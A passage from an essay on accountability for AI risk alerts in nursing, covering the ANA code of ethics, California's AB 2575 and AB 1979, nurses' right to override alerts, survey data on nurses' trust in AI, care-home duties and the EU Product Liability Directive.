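Others reply that a professional can't delegate her duty to software. A patient can't question a model or report it to a licensing board, so he needs a person who has promised to look after him and can be held to that promise. If nurses could excuse any mistake by pointing to a score, they would also have less reason to check it.

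This is right about the things a nurse can check. In the nebuliser case, we can fairly ask whether she took the patient's pulse again, looked up his blood tests and came back at 2:30. But she could not have found out at 2 a.m. whether the model works badly for people with asthma or whether 65 was a sensible threshold for surgical patients. The developer or the hospital could have found out months earlier, so they should answer for it. They had a duty to test what they gave her, even though she also had a duty to look after her patient.

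Developers have some control over how much of the burden of answering for alerts falls on nurses. A family doctor interviewed for *Implementation challenges of artificial intelligence (AI) in primary care* suspected that companies wanting to avoid all risk would list every possible diagnosis. A sepsis vendor could protect itself in a similar way by lowering its alert threshold. It would miss fewer patients, and so give families less to sue over, but nurses would get more false alerts and have to justify rejecting each one. Another doctor in the London study first thought a cancer-risk tool had relieved her of responsibility, then realised that she still had to decide whether to order the tests.

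### What the profession expects of nurses

Provision 4 of the American Nurses Association's *Code of Ethics for Nurses* (2025) gives nurses authority over nursing practice and makes them accountable for it. *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022), also from the association, had already applied this principle to software. It quotes an earlier edition of the Code, under which nurses remain accountable "even in instances of system or technology failure." An expert witness or a licensing board can refer to the Code, although it isn't a statute.

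The 2022 statement also makes nurses who bring AI into their practice responsible for ensuring that it is valid, but it accepts that trade secrets make transparency unrealistic to expect from many record systems. A staff nurse can't ensure the validity of a model she isn't allowed to inspect. The responsibility makes much more sense for a chief nursing officer who sits on the purchasing committee and can refuse to buy the model.

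*Provision 7* of the American Nurses Association's 2025 Code states that nurses "ought" to question the assumptions behind new technologies, and the Code's introduction explains that "ought" implies a moral imperative. A nurse can't question a model's assumptions without knowing what they are. This duty supports giving her the model's documentation, and perhaps training her to read it, more than it supports giving her a list of factors with every alert.

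The American Nurses Association has since acknowledged that responsibility is unclear. Experts it convened in April 2026 named unclear accountability and liability among the main risks of AI in nursing (American Nurses Association, 2026). HIT Consultant, a trade publication, reports that they described an "accountability vacuum" between the nurse, the institution and the developer. The association still says that nurses must remain "the accountable decision-makers for patient care" (American Nurses Association, *Artificial intelligence is changing nursing*, 2026).

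That position may become harder to hold as the models improve. Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, interviewed Goettl, the chief nursing officer of the association's parent organisation. He was enthusiastic about sepsis alerts because a model can connect a heart rate that rises slowly over six hours with a borderline fever and an old infection the patient forgot to mention. If a model can detect what nurses can't, "he looked fine to me" becomes a weaker reason for overriding it, but expecting nurses to catch the model's mistakes also becomes less reasonable.

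Wells and Park (2026) argue that nurses often have to use untested tools with no guidance on who is responsible for errors. Their report, *AI Comes for Nursing*, is from the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. They cite a union survey and the Scientific American article for this claim, so the report doesn't independently confirm either. They also held focus groups with nurses, and they combine nurses' experiences in a fictional nurse called Susan. While Susan is with one patient, a remote "virtual nurse" whose name and location she never learns tells her to check on another patient who is at risk of falling. If she stays and the second patient falls, the log will record the warning but may not record what she was doing for the first patient.

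### A right to override

Unions want the law to protect nurses who reject an alert. California came close to doing so with the Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), which the California Nurses Association co-sponsored. The bill would have required hospitals and clinics to tell staff that they could override decision-support software when their judgement, the standard of care or the law called for it. Capitol Weekly reports that it would also have banned employers from retaliating against workers solely for overrides within their scope of practice.

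The bill would also have blocked one legal defence. If a nurse follows a wrong alert and the patient is harmed, the developer could argue that her failure to override it was a superseding cause, meaning that it broke the connection between the faulty model and the injury. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would have barred this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the tool, which would include many hospitals. National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, presented this as a way to stop companies from scapegoating health workers.

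The California Hospital Association opposed the bill, objecting in its *Bill Tracker* that a hospital couldn't have taken action against a worker who overrode an alert, even if a patient was harmed. This concern is reasonable if the bill would have protected a nurse who dismissed an alert without looking at the patient. But a ban on retaliation *solely* for an override should still let the hospital discipline her for failing to examine him, although the two grounds could be hard to separate in practice.

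Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on September 30, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he praised the bill's aims and asked lawmakers to return to them. Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires licensed professionals to keep their independent judgement when AI informs care. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to make that independence possible. A nurse could cite AB 1979 to defend an override, but the explicit ban on retaliation was in AB 2575.

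The U.S. Senate's proposed *Right to Override Act* would require health care organisations to adopt a policy on using and overriding AI. According to Congress.wiki, it would also protect workers who override a recommendation or report a safety concern. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* would go further on explanation by giving registered nurses access to the inputs and key factors behind any recommendation used in direct patient care. Federal and European rules don't give nurses this right to an explanation of individual recommendations, and in Illinois it is so far only a proposal.

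Surveys suggest that many nurses don't feel free to override AI. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* (2026) reports on an August 2026 poll of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, which sells research on health technology. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI. More than half (57%) said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, 56% said managers treated AI output as objective despite missing context, and 33% were less willing to report a near miss.

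With 202 nurses, the 38% could easily be off by seven points by chance, and the nurses who answered may not be typical. The questions also covered more than risk alerts. Hospitals that rely on vetting should still worry about the answer on near misses, because they need staff to report the model's errors. A nurse who expects an override to count against her may follow the alert and say nothing.

In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, 40% of nurses whose employers used automated predictions said they couldn't change a score to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). The union campaigns against such tools, so its members may be more critical than other nurses. Preventing nurses from editing a score is also defensible, because the hospital needs the original to measure how well the model works. The hospital could keep the original score and let the nurse record her disagreement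 next to it, so that a reviewer would see both.

### Care homes and home care

These campaigns are mostly about licensed professionals, but many care workers aren't licensed. In England, for example, care workers don't have to join a professional register, although they do in Scotland and Wales. Much of the responsibility therefore falls on the employer.

Federal rules require American nursing homes to consult a resident's physician immediately when the resident's condition changes significantly. The duty applies with or without an alert, but an alert could be evidence that the home should have noticed the change. English regulations require care providers to ensure that staff are competent to give care safely and that equipment is safe to use. An English home that gives an untrained worker a phone showing "Score 71" and no instructions would struggle to show that it had met either requirement.

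Clear instructions also protect the worker if something goes wrong. If her employer tells her to ring a nurse whenever the alert sounds, and she does, she has done her job even if the alert was wrong. The nurse and the employer have to justify what happened next.

A worker still has to be free to act without an alert. If she finds her client confused and grey while the app shows a low risk score, waiting for the score to rise would be hard to defend. Instructions that cover only what to do when the alert sounds omit this situation.

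### The EU's new product liability rules

A malpractice claim depends on what the caregiver did wrong, but a patient can win a product liability claim over a defective product without showing that anyone was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier to bring such a claim over software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial change, including one made by a software update, can bring them under the new ones.

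Article 4 counts software as a product and treats a person or organisation that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. A European hospital that built its own sepsis model, as Duke did, could therefore be liable as a manufacturer. The damage covered includes death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm.

The patient has to prove that the software was defective, that he was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. Two articles help him if the vendor has all the information:

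- Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The court has to limit this to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
- Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the vendor doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively hard to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

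The directive's introductory text adds that a patient can show that proof is excessively difficult without having to explain how the AI system works. An opaque model therefore becomes a legal risk for the company that sells it, and that risk may encourage good records more than any duty to explain alerts to nurses.

But a wrong alert isn't automatically a defect. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a vendor says that three alerts in ten are right and that the model misses a fifth of deteriorating patients, one false alert or one missed patient is consistent with what the vendor described. The patient would have a better case if the model did much worse than the vendor claimed, or if the vendor knew that it failed for people with asthma and didn't say so. He would need results from many patients to show this.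 A SHAP list for his own alert might point his lawyer to the faulty input, but it wouldn't prove that the model was unsafe.

Under Article 13, a vendor's liability to the patient isn't reduced when a defect and someone else's mistake, such as a nurse's, together caused the injury. California's governor vetoed a similar protection. National law may still let the vendor recover part of the money from the hospital, so the nurse's decision could become an issue later.

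National law still governs the hospital's own negligence, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, so a nurse who loses her job over a defective alert can't use it to claim her lost wages from the vendor.
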